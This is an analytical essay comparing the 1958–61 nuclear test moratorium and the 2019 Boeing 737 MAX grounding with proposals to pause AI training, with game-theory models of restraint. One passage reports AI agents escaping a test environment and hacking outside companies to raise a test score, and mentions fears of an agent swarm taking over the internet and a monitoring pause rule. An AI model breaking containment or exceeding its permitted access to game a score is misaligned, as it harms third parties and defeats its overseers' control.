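The Soviet Union announced a halt to its nuclear tests on 31 March 1958. It had just finished a series of tests and the United States was about to begin one, so Eisenhower dismissed the move as a gimmick. He proposed that scientists from both sides first study how to detect secret tests. The scientists met in Geneva that summer and concluded that about 170 monitoring posts could detect 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. A kiloton is the force of 1,000 tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb was about 15 kilotons.

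On 22 August 1958, the day after the scientists finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year from the start of treaty talks if the Soviet Union did not test either (Eisenhower, 1958, *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*). The talks were to open on 31 October, and all three powers hurried through more tests in the weeks before. The yearly totals come from the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*.

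| Year | United States | Soviet Union | Britain | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 32 | 16 | 7 | 0 |
| 1958 | 77 | 34 | 5 | 0 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1961 | 10 | 59 | 0 | 2 |
| 1962 | 96 | 79 | 2 | 1 |
| 1963 | 47 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The Soviet Union kept testing for a few days after the talks opened. In *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, issued on 7 November, Eisenhower (1958) said that these tests released the United States from its offer, but that the country would continue its suspension for the time being. The Soviet tests then stopped. If Eisenhower had resumed testing at once, the moratorium would probably have lasted a week.

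The moratorium was never a single written agreement. In August 1959 the Soviet Union promised not to resume testing unless the Western powers did, according to The Press' *Atom Tests* (1959). That December, Eisenhower (1959), in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, let the American promise lapse. The United States now considered itself free to test and promised only to announce any tests beforehand, but it went another 20 months without testing.

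The 1958 moratorium had no written text, so the two sides also had no agreed definition of a test. Eisenhower had said that "laboratory-type experimentation" would continue. From January 1960 the Los Alamos laboratory secretly ran 35 experiments with nuclear yields equal to less than a pound of TNT. American officials did not count these as tests, and the Soviet government had no chance to object.

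The moratorium bound three governments and no companies. Most of the burden fell on the weapons laboratories and the armed forces. Time reported in 1959 that the halt was seriously hindering American research on compact weapons with less fallout, and that Eisenhower had overruled the Defense Department and the AEC to extend it. He could do that because the laboratories worked for the government. A president who wanted to halt AI training would have to stop private companies, which can go to court, lobby Congress and try to move their work abroad.

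None of the three governments could force the others to keep to the halt. They had not agreed on any inspectors or penalties, so each monitored the others with its own instruments and could respond to a violation only by testing again.

### Earthquakes or explosions

Monitors can detect a nuclear test in the atmosphere from its sound and radioactive debris. But an underground test shakes the earth much as a small earthquake does, and the Geneva talks stalled over how to tell tests from earthquakes.

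Data from American underground tests in the autumn of 1958 led Air Force analysts to conclude that far more earthquakes than expected would look like explosions. In January 1959 the United States told the Soviet Union that the Geneva experts had been too optimistic. Soviet negotiators disputed the numbers and suspected that the United States wanted a pretext for leaving the talks. The analysts had in fact greatly overestimated how many small earthquakes occur on Soviet territory, but their work was so secret that the error took several years to come out.

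Meanwhile the mistake shaped American policy. In July 1959 Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, told him that inspectors might have to visit the sites of about 1,715 suspicious tremors a year in the Soviet Union. With fewer visits, they would have almost no chance of catching a series of tests below five kilotons.

Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, raised a second worry. He had worked out that a huge underground cavity would muffle an explosion, so that in theory a 100-kiloton bomb could look like one of half a kiloton. Hiding a test this way was hardly practical, since even a 10-kiloton bomb needed a hole of about a million cubic metres. But nobody could refute the theory, and Eisenhower concluded that it "appeared impossible to control underground tests".

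The two sides then bargained over how many suspicious events inspectors could visit each year. In 1960 the United States and Britain asked for 20 inspections and the Soviet Union offered three. By early 1963 the West had lowered its demand to between eight and ten, and President John F. Kennedy would have accepted five, but the Soviet Union would allow no more than two or three.

The two governments wanted different things from inspection, so this small gap does not fully explain the failure. Eisenhower hoped inspection would open up Soviet society to outside observers, which the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, feared. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak his country was. The Americans also disagreed among themselves about how good the system had to be. Eisenhower wanted enough inspection to deter cheating, while conservative Republicans in the Senate insisted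 on a system that nobody could evade, and better seismology could not have satisfied all of these parties.

### An outsider tests

France had not promised to stop testing. It exploded its first nuclear weapon in the Algerian Sahara on 13 February 1960 and had carried out five tests by the end of 1961. France had a strong reason to stay out of the halt, because joining would have left it without a tested weapon while the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain already had theirs.

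Protest did not stop France's tests. Ghana's leader, Kwame Nkrumah, wrote to France months before the first explosion asking it to give up the plan, but France went ahead. Fallout from that explosion reached Nigeria, according to *Britain's Safety Arguments*, a history of the episode, and Nigeria expelled the French ambassador after the third test. In *Beyond the Cold War and decolonization*, Mayoux (2026) argues that Nigeria's rivalry with Ghana explains the expulsion at least as well as fear of fallout does. The Nigerian prime minister, Abubakar Tafawa Balewa, had said privately that the fallout never alarmed him.

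The three established powers kept their own tests suspended for another year and a half. They could do so with little risk because France was many years behind them. But France was an American ally, and Soviet negotiators complained in 1961 that its tests could benefit the whole Western alliance. The Soviet promise of 1959 depended on what "the Western Powers" did, and nobody had settled whether that term included France.

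### How fast each side tested again

The Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961, Washington time, that it would resume testing, and exploded a bomb on 1 September. The White House (1961) replied that the Soviet government had created the crisis over Berlin and was using it as a pretext.

American intelligence agencies gave their own explanation a week later in the CIA's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961). Soviet generals had growing technical reasons to test, above all to develop defences against missiles, and Khrushchev wanted to look strong over Berlin. The agencies thought he had probably made the decision in late July. They also thought that preparations at the test sites, which the moratorium did not forbid, had been under way for many months in case he decided to test.

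A Soviet diplomat gave another reason that September, which was that the United States had carried out many more tests than the Soviet Union. A halt meant the Soviet Union would remain behind.

Kennedy had also been moving toward resuming tests. In late July he approved preparations for tests that would take place in 1962 at the earliest, and in early August he told his advisers that the United States should "clearly resume testing fairly soon". He hesitated mainly because of world opinion, and the Soviet announcement removed that concern.

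The Soviet Union carried out all 59 of its 1961 tests in the last four months of the year, including one of about 50 megatons, the largest nuclear test ever. The United States responded with an underground test on 15 September, two weeks after the first Soviet one. It was only 2.6 kilotons, though Kennedy had wanted something bigger than the Soviet bomb. The United States did not resume atmospheric tests until 25 April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet Union did.

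In his address *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (White House, 1962), Kennedy explained the delay and promised "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". Some people had suggested trying another moratorium while keeping American laboratories ready to test. Kennedy said this was impossible because top scientists would not spend years preparing an experiment that might never happen.

Kennedy was defending his own decision to test, and he probably overstated the difficulty. After 1963 the United States did keep itself ready to resume testing in the atmosphere, but its scientists could still conduct underground tests, which a complete halt would also have prohibited. The problem he described would be serious for an AI halt, in which companies might secretly prepare to resume training while inspectors' skills and governments' attention faded.

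The Soviet head start mattered less than it might have because the United States had time to respond. Kennedy said the 1961 tests had not by themselves given the Soviet Union nuclear superiority, because its scientists needed two or three years to analyse the results and prepare further tests.

### The ban of 1963

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war and made both more eager for an agreement. They still could not agree on inspections, so they stopped trying to ban underground tests. The treaty they signed with Britain on 5 August 1963 bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Each country could watch for such explosions from outside the others' territory, so the treaty needed no inspectors.

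The treaty was also easier to accept for military reasons. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff had opposed giving up tests, but they supported this treaty on condition that underground testing continued and monitoring improved. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

The treaty ended most of the fallout that had alarmed the public, although France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. It did little to slow weapons development. By the Arms Control Association's count, about 1,450 of the world's 2,056 nuclear tests took place after 1963, nearly all of them underground. Governments had kept the halt on tests that were easy to detect but dropped it for underground tests, where it would have restricted their weapons programs most.

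### Four days in March 2019

On 29 October 2018 a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. Suspicion soon fell on MCAS, software that Boeing had added to make the plane handle like older 737s. The software could push the nose down without a command from the pilots, and it relied on a single external sensor that measured the angle of the oncoming air. A faulty reading from that sensor could force the plane into a dive, according to Business Jet Traveler.

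The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, told pilots in November how to respond and let the plane keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. In December an internal FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could have about 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's several decades of flying. The agency judged the risk acceptable for the few months Boeing needed to fix the problem.

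Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after take-off, and killed all 157 people on board. Regulators then acted in this order, by local date:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10 March | The crash near Addis Ababa. Ethiopian Airlines grounds its other MAX planes |
| 11 March | China grounds the MAX, the first large regulator to do so. Indonesia follows. The FAA lets it fly |
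| 12 March | Singapore, Australia, Malaysia, Britain and the European Union suspend it. The FAA again declines |
| 13 March | Canada bars the plane, and the United States grounds it a few hours later |
| 14 March | Japan bars it |

The FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying, arguing that it had no evidence of a fault common to both crashes. Nobody had yet read the Ethiopian plane's flight recorders, and the crashes could have had different causes. On 11 March, the agency told foreign regulators in its *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2019) that its staff were supporting the Ethiopian investigation. The next day, its acting head, Daniel Elwell, said a review of the 737 MAX's record gave no basis for grounding it. Boeing said it had full confidence in the plane, and its chief executive called President Trump to say the same.

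China's regulator based its decision on similarities between the crashes. Both involved new planes of the same model and happened shortly after take-off. The MAX had made only slightly more than half a million flights, so two fatal crashes meant a rate of three or four per million, many times the rate for older 737s. Two accidents are a very small sample, but waiting for better evidence would have put more passengers at risk.

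*Boeing 737 Max 8s grounded in US, Canada after crashes* (Miller and Gillies, 2019) reports that some 40 other countries had already barred the plane by the time the United States acted. By then, new evidence from the wreckage also showed how the Ethiopian plane was configured just after take-off, and refined satellite data showed a flight path similar to the Lion Air plane's. Even then, Elwell cited only "the possibility of a shared cause", according to *The Grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX* (The Regulatory Review, 2019). Investigators later confirmed that a false sensor reading had set off MCAS in both crashes.

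Boeing recommended the grounding of the 737 MAX on the day it happened, while repeating that it had full confidence in the plane. The recommendation required little sacrifice, since most of the world had already grounded the plane.

### Who could stop whom

No treaty or international body ordered the grounding. Every state controls its own airspace and licenses its own airlines, so each regulator could act without waiting for agreement. Each also had good reason to act, because grounding a dangerous plane protected its own passengers whatever other countries did, and Boeing, an American company, bore most of the cost. The incentives resembled those behind travel bans during an outbreak.

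The United States, as the maker's home country, had the most to lose and was among the last to ground the 737 MAX. China fits this pattern less well. It had about a quarter of the fleet, more than any other country, and still acted first, though it did not have to worry about Boeing's workers or shareholders.

The FAA's order took effect immediately. Planes already in the air could finish their flights but not take off again, according to Justia's *Federal Aviation Administration March 18, 2019* (2019). Compliance was easy to check because an airliner needs a runway, air traffic controllers and an insurer, and anyone with a radio receiver can track it. Airlines also had little reason to cheat, since few passengers wanted to board the plane.

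### What it took to fly again

The order set no end date and listed no conditions for lifting it. Boeing expected to finish its new software within weeks, and kept building planes it could not deliver until it stopped production in January 2020. But testers found further problems, and foreign regulators no longer trusted the FAA to judge the plane for them. The FAA cleared the MAX to return on 18 November 2020, after a 20-month review. It required airlines and Boeing to do the following:

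- **Software:** install a version of MCAS that compares two sensors, acts only once each time they detect a problem, and never overpowers the pilots.
- **Wiring and warnings:** separate some wires that control the tail, and make sure an alert appears when the sensors disagree.
- **Pilots:** train every MAX pilot in a flight simulator, which Boeing had worked hard to avoid when it first sold the plane.
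- **Stored planes:** test the sensors on each plane and fly it once without passengers.

The FAA also took back from Boeing the job of approving each new MAX before delivery. The European Union finished its review in January 2021. China approved the changes that December, but its airlines did not fly passengers on the plane again until January 2023, almost four years after the crash.

In January 2020 Boeing put its costs at $18.6 billion. That included $8.3 billion to compensate airlines, $6.3 billion for making planes more slowly and expensively, and $4 billion for the interruption in production. Over the 20 months of the American grounding, that is $930 million a month, about 14 times the estimate given earlier for an idle cluster of 100,000 AI chips. The total left out cancelled orders. Airlines, suppliers and their workers also had losses, and not all of them got compensation.

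Airbus, Boeing's only large rival, kept selling its competing plane during the grounding, and in 2019 it delivered more than twice as many airliners as Boeing. It couldn't take all of Boeing's customers because its factories already had years of orders to fill. An AI company that had to stop training alone would have less protection, because its customers can switch to another model in minutes.

The 737 MAX grounding ended because engineers found a specific fault, fixed it and showed regulators that the repair worked. A halt based on a general fear of more capable AI would have no such fault to repair, so the conditions for resuming would be much harder to write.

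Regulators also already had the power to ground the 737 MAX. The FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019) is an emergency order under existing aviation law, and Boeing could not sell a plane anywhere without a regulator's approval. Amodei's proposed law would give American agencies a comparable power to block AI training, but Congress has not passed it.

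The 737 MAX was grounded after two crashes had killed 346 people. After the first crash, which killed 189, the FAA had a suspected cause and an official estimate that more crashes were likely, but it still let the plane fly. Without the second crash, in Ethiopia, Boeing would probably have installed its new software in the spring of 2019 while airlines kept flying the plane.

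## How companies and governments have answered calls to slow AI

Regulators could order airlines to ground the 737 MAX, but people who want AI development slowed have mostly had to ask. They have done so several times since 2023, and the responses are the most direct evidence of how AI companies and their governments treat a request for restraint when experts disagree about the danger.

### The six-month pause of 2023

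In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter to AI developers. It asked them to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if developers did not stop quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

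No leading developer paused in response to the letter, and no government imposed a moratorium. Google was training Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4, during the proposed six-month pause. Elon Musk signed the letter the same month he registered a new AI company, xAI. The company released its first model that November, but it was weaker than GPT-4 and so within the letter's proposed limit.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the time. Models then could not act coherently on their own or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying them to learn about the risks of later systems would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The point is reasonable for technical research, but the letter's signatories also wanted the time used to set up regulators and auditing,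 which did not depend on what the models could do.

### From employees to chief executives

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach forced the company to pause its model training.

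The employees' letter "Pacing the Frontier" came out a week later. It had 1,324 signatures, including that of Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist (Willison, 2026). OpenAI also endorsed the letter as a company, saying in a statement reproduced by thezvi that AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. The endorsement did not commit OpenAI to slowing down.

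In June, Amodei said that governments should block the release of unsafe models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). On 12 September he went further, saying he wanted developers to improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the agents in the Hugging Face attack had worked together against targets nobody had told them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

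Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. The second step needs government help, partly because competition law makes it risky for rivals to agree to hold back a product. Amodei also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training".

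Altman agreed within hours, and Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the general direction. On 29 September six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." By early December, eleven weeks after Amodei's essay, no new laws had passed (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

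The companies tried again on 30 November. Amodei outlined the law described earlier, with its wait between models and its power to block training. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed "evolving limits" on how smart AI becomes relative to people, and wanted developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each new threshold. But the essay also calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Downes (2026), commenting on the essay, dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a bit harsh, because although an evolving limit restrains nobody until someone sets a number, the requirement to demonstrate safeguards could stop a company for a long time if an outsider judged the evidence.

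### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. He argued that large developers can absorb the fixed costs of testing and auditing, but start-ups and makers of small custom models cannot.

This is a fair objection to some of the plan. Legislators have tried to meet it by exempting companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, although Lawfare notes that start-ups dispute whether such exemptions spare them. The objection is weaker against a limit on frontier training, because only a few companies can afford such training and several of them are asking for the limit. A limit could still protect those companies from a rich newcomer.

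In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) criticises Amodei. Karpf agrees that a commercial race is dangerous and wants regulation, but doesn't think the company winning the race should set the pace for everyone.

### Washington, London and Beijing

Between September and November, Trump became more willing to talk about the danger of AI, but his opposition to strong binding rules hardly changed. He denied the problem at first, calling fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" on 14 September, the Associated Press reported. Three weeks later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In early November, according to Reuters, he said "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but also that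 "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

Other American politicians were also reluctant to take instruction from the companies. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) described AI leaders in October as a growing political liability. Some Democrats wanted a different kind of slowdown, a moratorium on data centres, and by July that push was entering the party's mainstream, according to *AI's Economic Reckoning* (Guggenheim, 2026).

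Britain has offered the most ambitious diplomatic plan. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Hassabis endorsed the call the same day. The compact would not limit training. Burnham wants countries to agree on international principles before Britain passes an AI law.

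China's government has also called for international cooperation on AI safety, but its main public plans aim to speed up adoption. In July 2025 it proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. A month later its "AI Plus" plan set a target of 70% adoption of new AI applications by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024, but Alibaba's chief executive said in September 2025 that the company's goal was superintelligence. None of the executives who backed Amodei's September call runs a Chinese company.

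The United States and China have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauds. Like the nuclear notification treaty, a hotline requires neither side to stop anything. Amodei also wants the United States to keep restricting chip exports to China while it seeks an agreement on safety. The Chinese government could easily see this as a plan to slow both countries while keeping China behind.

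### The cryptography request

In the autumn, the US government reportedly asked two companies to stop using AI to look for weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private. This request was much narrower than a training halt.

In July, Anthropic published two new cryptographic attacks, described in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). One weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other worked on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

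Less publicly, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google were telling the government that progress was faster than they had expected. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough compute. Intelligence officials worried that China might steal the work.

The New York Times reported on 3 December that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to halt cryptography research. Any further work was to go to a small team coordinating closely with the agency, according to the summary in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). VandeHei also reports a request to pause and says it is unclear whether all the companies complied. But the NSA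 pushed back on such reports on 8 December, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026), so what it asked for remains in dispute.

In a joint statement on 5 December, published by Anthropic (2026), the two companies said that each had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and that these were not an immediate threat to the public. They did not announce a pause. The table lists what they said they were doing.

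| Activity | Position on 5 December |
|---|---|
| Testing what new models can do against cryptography | Defended as best practice |
| Access to the findings | Restricted |
| Publishing the methods and exact discovery dates | Withheld |
| Use of their models to develop new attacks | More safeguards being added |
| Moving their own systems to safer encryption | Brought forward to the first half of 2027 |

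The statement leaves open whether the companies stopped any research beyond testing, or moved it to a small team as the NSA had reportedly asked.

Anthropic and OpenAI argue that they should continue because finding a weakness early gives defenders time to replace the encryption. They cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. The argument is strong if defenders can move to new encryption before attackers find or steal the method. It is weaker if replacing old systems takes many years, and the government was unsure how urgent the problem was. On 2 December the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat", but in a statement with two other agencies it said there was no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have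 Always Existed* (2026) quotes both notices.

A pause in cryptography research should be far easier to get than a halt to AI training, because it affects one field and a handful of companies, and code-breaking is not what their customers pay for. Even so, the clearest result was secrecy, which requires little sacrifice from the companies and also stops rivals from copying their methods.

The US government may be restraining AI more than it admits. VandeHei reports that the NSA occasionally slows unreleased models and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. If so, the administration is privately doing some of what a regulator would do, while publicly opposing robust regulation. Secret restraint might reduce the danger, but it can't reassure China, which has no way to know about it.

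### What became of the companies' own conditions

Some companies had promised in writing to stop under certain conditions. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' abilities outran its safety measures. It dropped that promise in February 2026. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It provides for a delay if Anthropic's leaders believe both that the company is leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that stopping training while competitors continued would not help anyone.

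The new policy's condition for stopping is looser because it now depends on how far along Anthropic's rivals are as well as on how dangerous its own models are. Defenders of the change say that the public gets more information about the risks and outside evaluators have a larger role under the new policy, and both may be true.

OpenAI's equivalent is its Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version requires safeguards before release for models with "high" capability in a dangerous field, and during development for those with "critical" capability. In it, OpenAI also says it will halt further development at the critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable protection.

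On 1 September 2026 OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached the critical threshold for cybersecurity. It still planned to release Astra broadly and soon, but to limit its most powerful cyber abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Reaching the threshold therefore led OpenAI to restrict the model but not to withhold it. This could be consistent with OpenAI's framework if the safeguards were good enough, which OpenAI itself judged.

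The pauses that did happen seem to owe little to these documents. OpenAI stopped training after the July breach and delayed it again in September after another security failure. Anthropic's six-week delay did not follow any specific incident. Amodei said the aim was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. In all three cases managers chose to pause and could decide when to resume. Amodei has also said that Anthropic would stop altogether if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely, but the company would make that judgement itself too.

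OpenAI has one rule that stops work by default. When its monitoring system flags possibly dangerous activity by an AI agent, staff must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. Such a rule is easy to follow because pausing one agent by mistake wastes little work, unlike stopping a frontier training run.

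### How far experts disagree

The largest survey of AI researchers, run by Katja Grace and colleagues in late 2023, had 2,778 respondents. The median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, at 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording. Between 38% and 51% of respondents put it at 10% or more. Similar shares wanted AI progress to be faster and slower.

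People who forecast as a hobby or for a living tend to be less worried than AI specialists. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI specialists gave a median estimate of 3% for human extinction caused by AI by 2100. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting world events, gave 0.38%. The institute then had a group of worried participants and a group of sceptics discuss the question for weeks. Afterwards, the worried group still put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at about 20%, and the sceptics still put it at about 0.1%.

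These estimates all predate the events of 2026 and may be out of date. Their spread is still informative, because well-informed people debated them at length and barely narrowed it.

Much of the current dispute is about whether AI will soon improve itself faster than people can control it. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that the typical Anthropic engineer produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as two years earlier, and that AI wrote 80% of the company's code. It argues that Anthropic has understated both the risk and the difficulty of controlling it. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa says the extra code suggests that AI is just a helpful tool.

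Giansiracusa is right that more code need not mean faster progress, but METR found more direct evidence of speed: Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. That supports the alarmed side on speed, though it doesn't settle whether faster progress would end in disaster. The Hugging Face attack showed that a group of agents could pursue a goal in ways its developer didn't want. Sceptics can reply that the damage was small and that OpenAI has since improved its monitoring. Amodei's prediction of a far more dangerous swarm within 12 months is at least specific enough to check when that period ends in September 2027.

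### Belief and interest

A large part of the disagreement is probably sincere, although some sceptics suspect that the warnings are a business strategy because they make a company's products sound powerful. Participants in the forecasting study had no AI company to promote, yet they disagreed by a factor of about 200.

People's interests are easier to see in the terms they propose. Amodei and Trump would each accept a slowdown that preserved the position he already had, whatever he believed about the danger. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Trump would accept guardrails that don't leave the United States far behind China.

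Profit alone still doesn't explain some of the behaviour. Anthropic announced its delay 11 days after a stock market debut that raised $81 billion, when it had strong reasons to promise new investors rapid growth. Many OpenAI and Anthropic employees were about to become very rich from their companies' success when colleagues signed the July letter. Signing risked little, since the signatories asked only for tools. But VandeHei and Allen report that some staff at the two companies now want to stop training new models entirely, which could cost them a great deal of money.

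## Who gains by complying

Whether a government or company stops depends on what it would gain by continuing, which depends partly on what its rivals do. Game theorists list these gains in a table of payoffs. The payoffs in this section are invented unless attributed to a named work, but readers can use them to work out when stopping is the better choice.

### Two payoff tables

In the first table, two countries, A and B, each decide whether to join an oil stock release. A's payoff comes first in each cell and B's second.

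| | B joins | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **A joins** | 5, 5 | 0, 2 |
| **A holds back** | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

A gets 5 if both countries join and 0 if it joins alone. If it holds back, it gets 2 whatever B does. Each country therefore wants to do what it expects the other to do, which makes this a coordination problem. A does better on average by joining if it thinks the chance that B will join is above 40%. A meeting or a published list of pledges can make A that confident, and once both have joined, neither gains by leaving.

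In the second table, the two countries decide whether to stop something that benefits them.

| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A continues** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here A does better by continuing, both if B stops (5 instead of 3) and if B continues (1 instead of 0). B is in the same position. Both end up with 1 when they could have had 3 by stopping, which makes this a restraint problem. A promise from B doesn't help, because A wants to continue even when it is certain that B will stop.

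Political scientists have used this distinction since the early 1980s to explain why some agreements largely enforce themselves while others need monitoring and some response to cheating. Duncan Snidal, in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma* (1985), criticised treating every cooperation problem as the second kind. Scott Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* (2007) gives "mutual restraint" its own category, for benefits that exist only if countries refrain from something, such as testing nuclear weapons. An AI halt belongs in that category. If one country releases too little oil, another can release more, but a developer that stops training can't make up for one that continues.

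Most of the actions in the earlier cases resemble one table more than the other.

| Action | Closer to | What a party gains by not doing it |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing oil stocks | Coordination | A fuller reserve |
| Keeping fuel exports open | Restraint | Cheaper fuel at home |
| Cutting oil demand in 1979 | Restraint | More fuel while others save |
| Reporting an outbreak | Restraint | No travel or trade bans, for a time |
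| Keeping borders open during an outbreak | Restraint | A short delay and credit with voters |
| Reporting a nuclear accident that neighbours can measure | Coordination | Very little |
| Reporting a small release of radioactive material | Restraint | No blame |
| Suspending nuclear tests | Restraint | Better weapons |
| Closing Chernobyl | Restraint | Electricity |
| Grounding another country's airliner | Coordination | Very little |
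| Pausing AI training | Restraint | A lead over rivals |

Some of these cases fit the tables only loosely. Releasing American oil in 2026 and grounding the 737 MAX were easier than the first table implies, because each was worth doing whatever other countries did. The offer of money changed Ukraine's payoffs for closing Chernobyl. Outbreak reporting resembles the second table only over many years, during which each country sometimes has the disease and sometimes needs the warning.

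### When repeated dealings are enough

The second table describes a single choice. Rivals that face the same choice every month can punish past cheating, and this sometimes makes restraint worthwhile.

T is the payoff from continuing while the other side stops (5 in the table), R is the payoff when both stop (3), and P is the payoff when both continue (1). The discount factor d is what a point next month is worth today, for example 0.9 points. Suppose one side cheats unnoticed for k months, and the other side then resumes training permanently.

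- **Stopping for good** pays R every month, which is worth R/(1 − d) in total.
- **Cheating** pays T for k months and P from then on, which is worth [T(1 − d^k) + P × d^k]/(1 − d).

Setting the first at least equal to the second and simplifying gives the condition for restraint:

d^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With the numbers in the table, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. If cheating is discovered after one month, restraint holds when d is at least 0.5, a threshold even an impatient government could meet. If discovery takes four months, d must be at least about 0.84, and if it takes a year, about 0.94.

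The discount factor also falls when a party thinks the contest may end soon. A perfectly patient company that sees a 20% chance each month of the contest ending has a monthly discount factor of 0.8. It would keep to an agreement if its rivals could detect cheating within three months, because 0.8³ is 0.51, but not if they needed four, because 0.8⁴ is 0.41.

This assumes that the two sides return to an even contest once the cheating is known, which was roughly true when nuclear testing resumed in 1961. But if a breakout in AI settled the contest, the cheater would get 5 in every later month and would never be punished. Because 5 is more than 3, restraint would not be the better choice at any value of d. Patience would strengthen the incentive to cheat, since a party that cares about the distant future values a permanent prize more.

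The other side would then have to catch the breakout before it succeeded. If a cheater permanently got 5 after succeeding and 1 after failing, and the two were equally likely, cheating would average 3, the same as complying. Cheating would be the better choice whenever the chance of being caught in time was below one-half.

### Gan's model of an AI pause

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) asks how long two countries could keep up a pause under this kind of threat. Gan considers a leader and a follower six months behind. Both stop improving their AI but continue safety research and keep adding compute, which doubles every six months.

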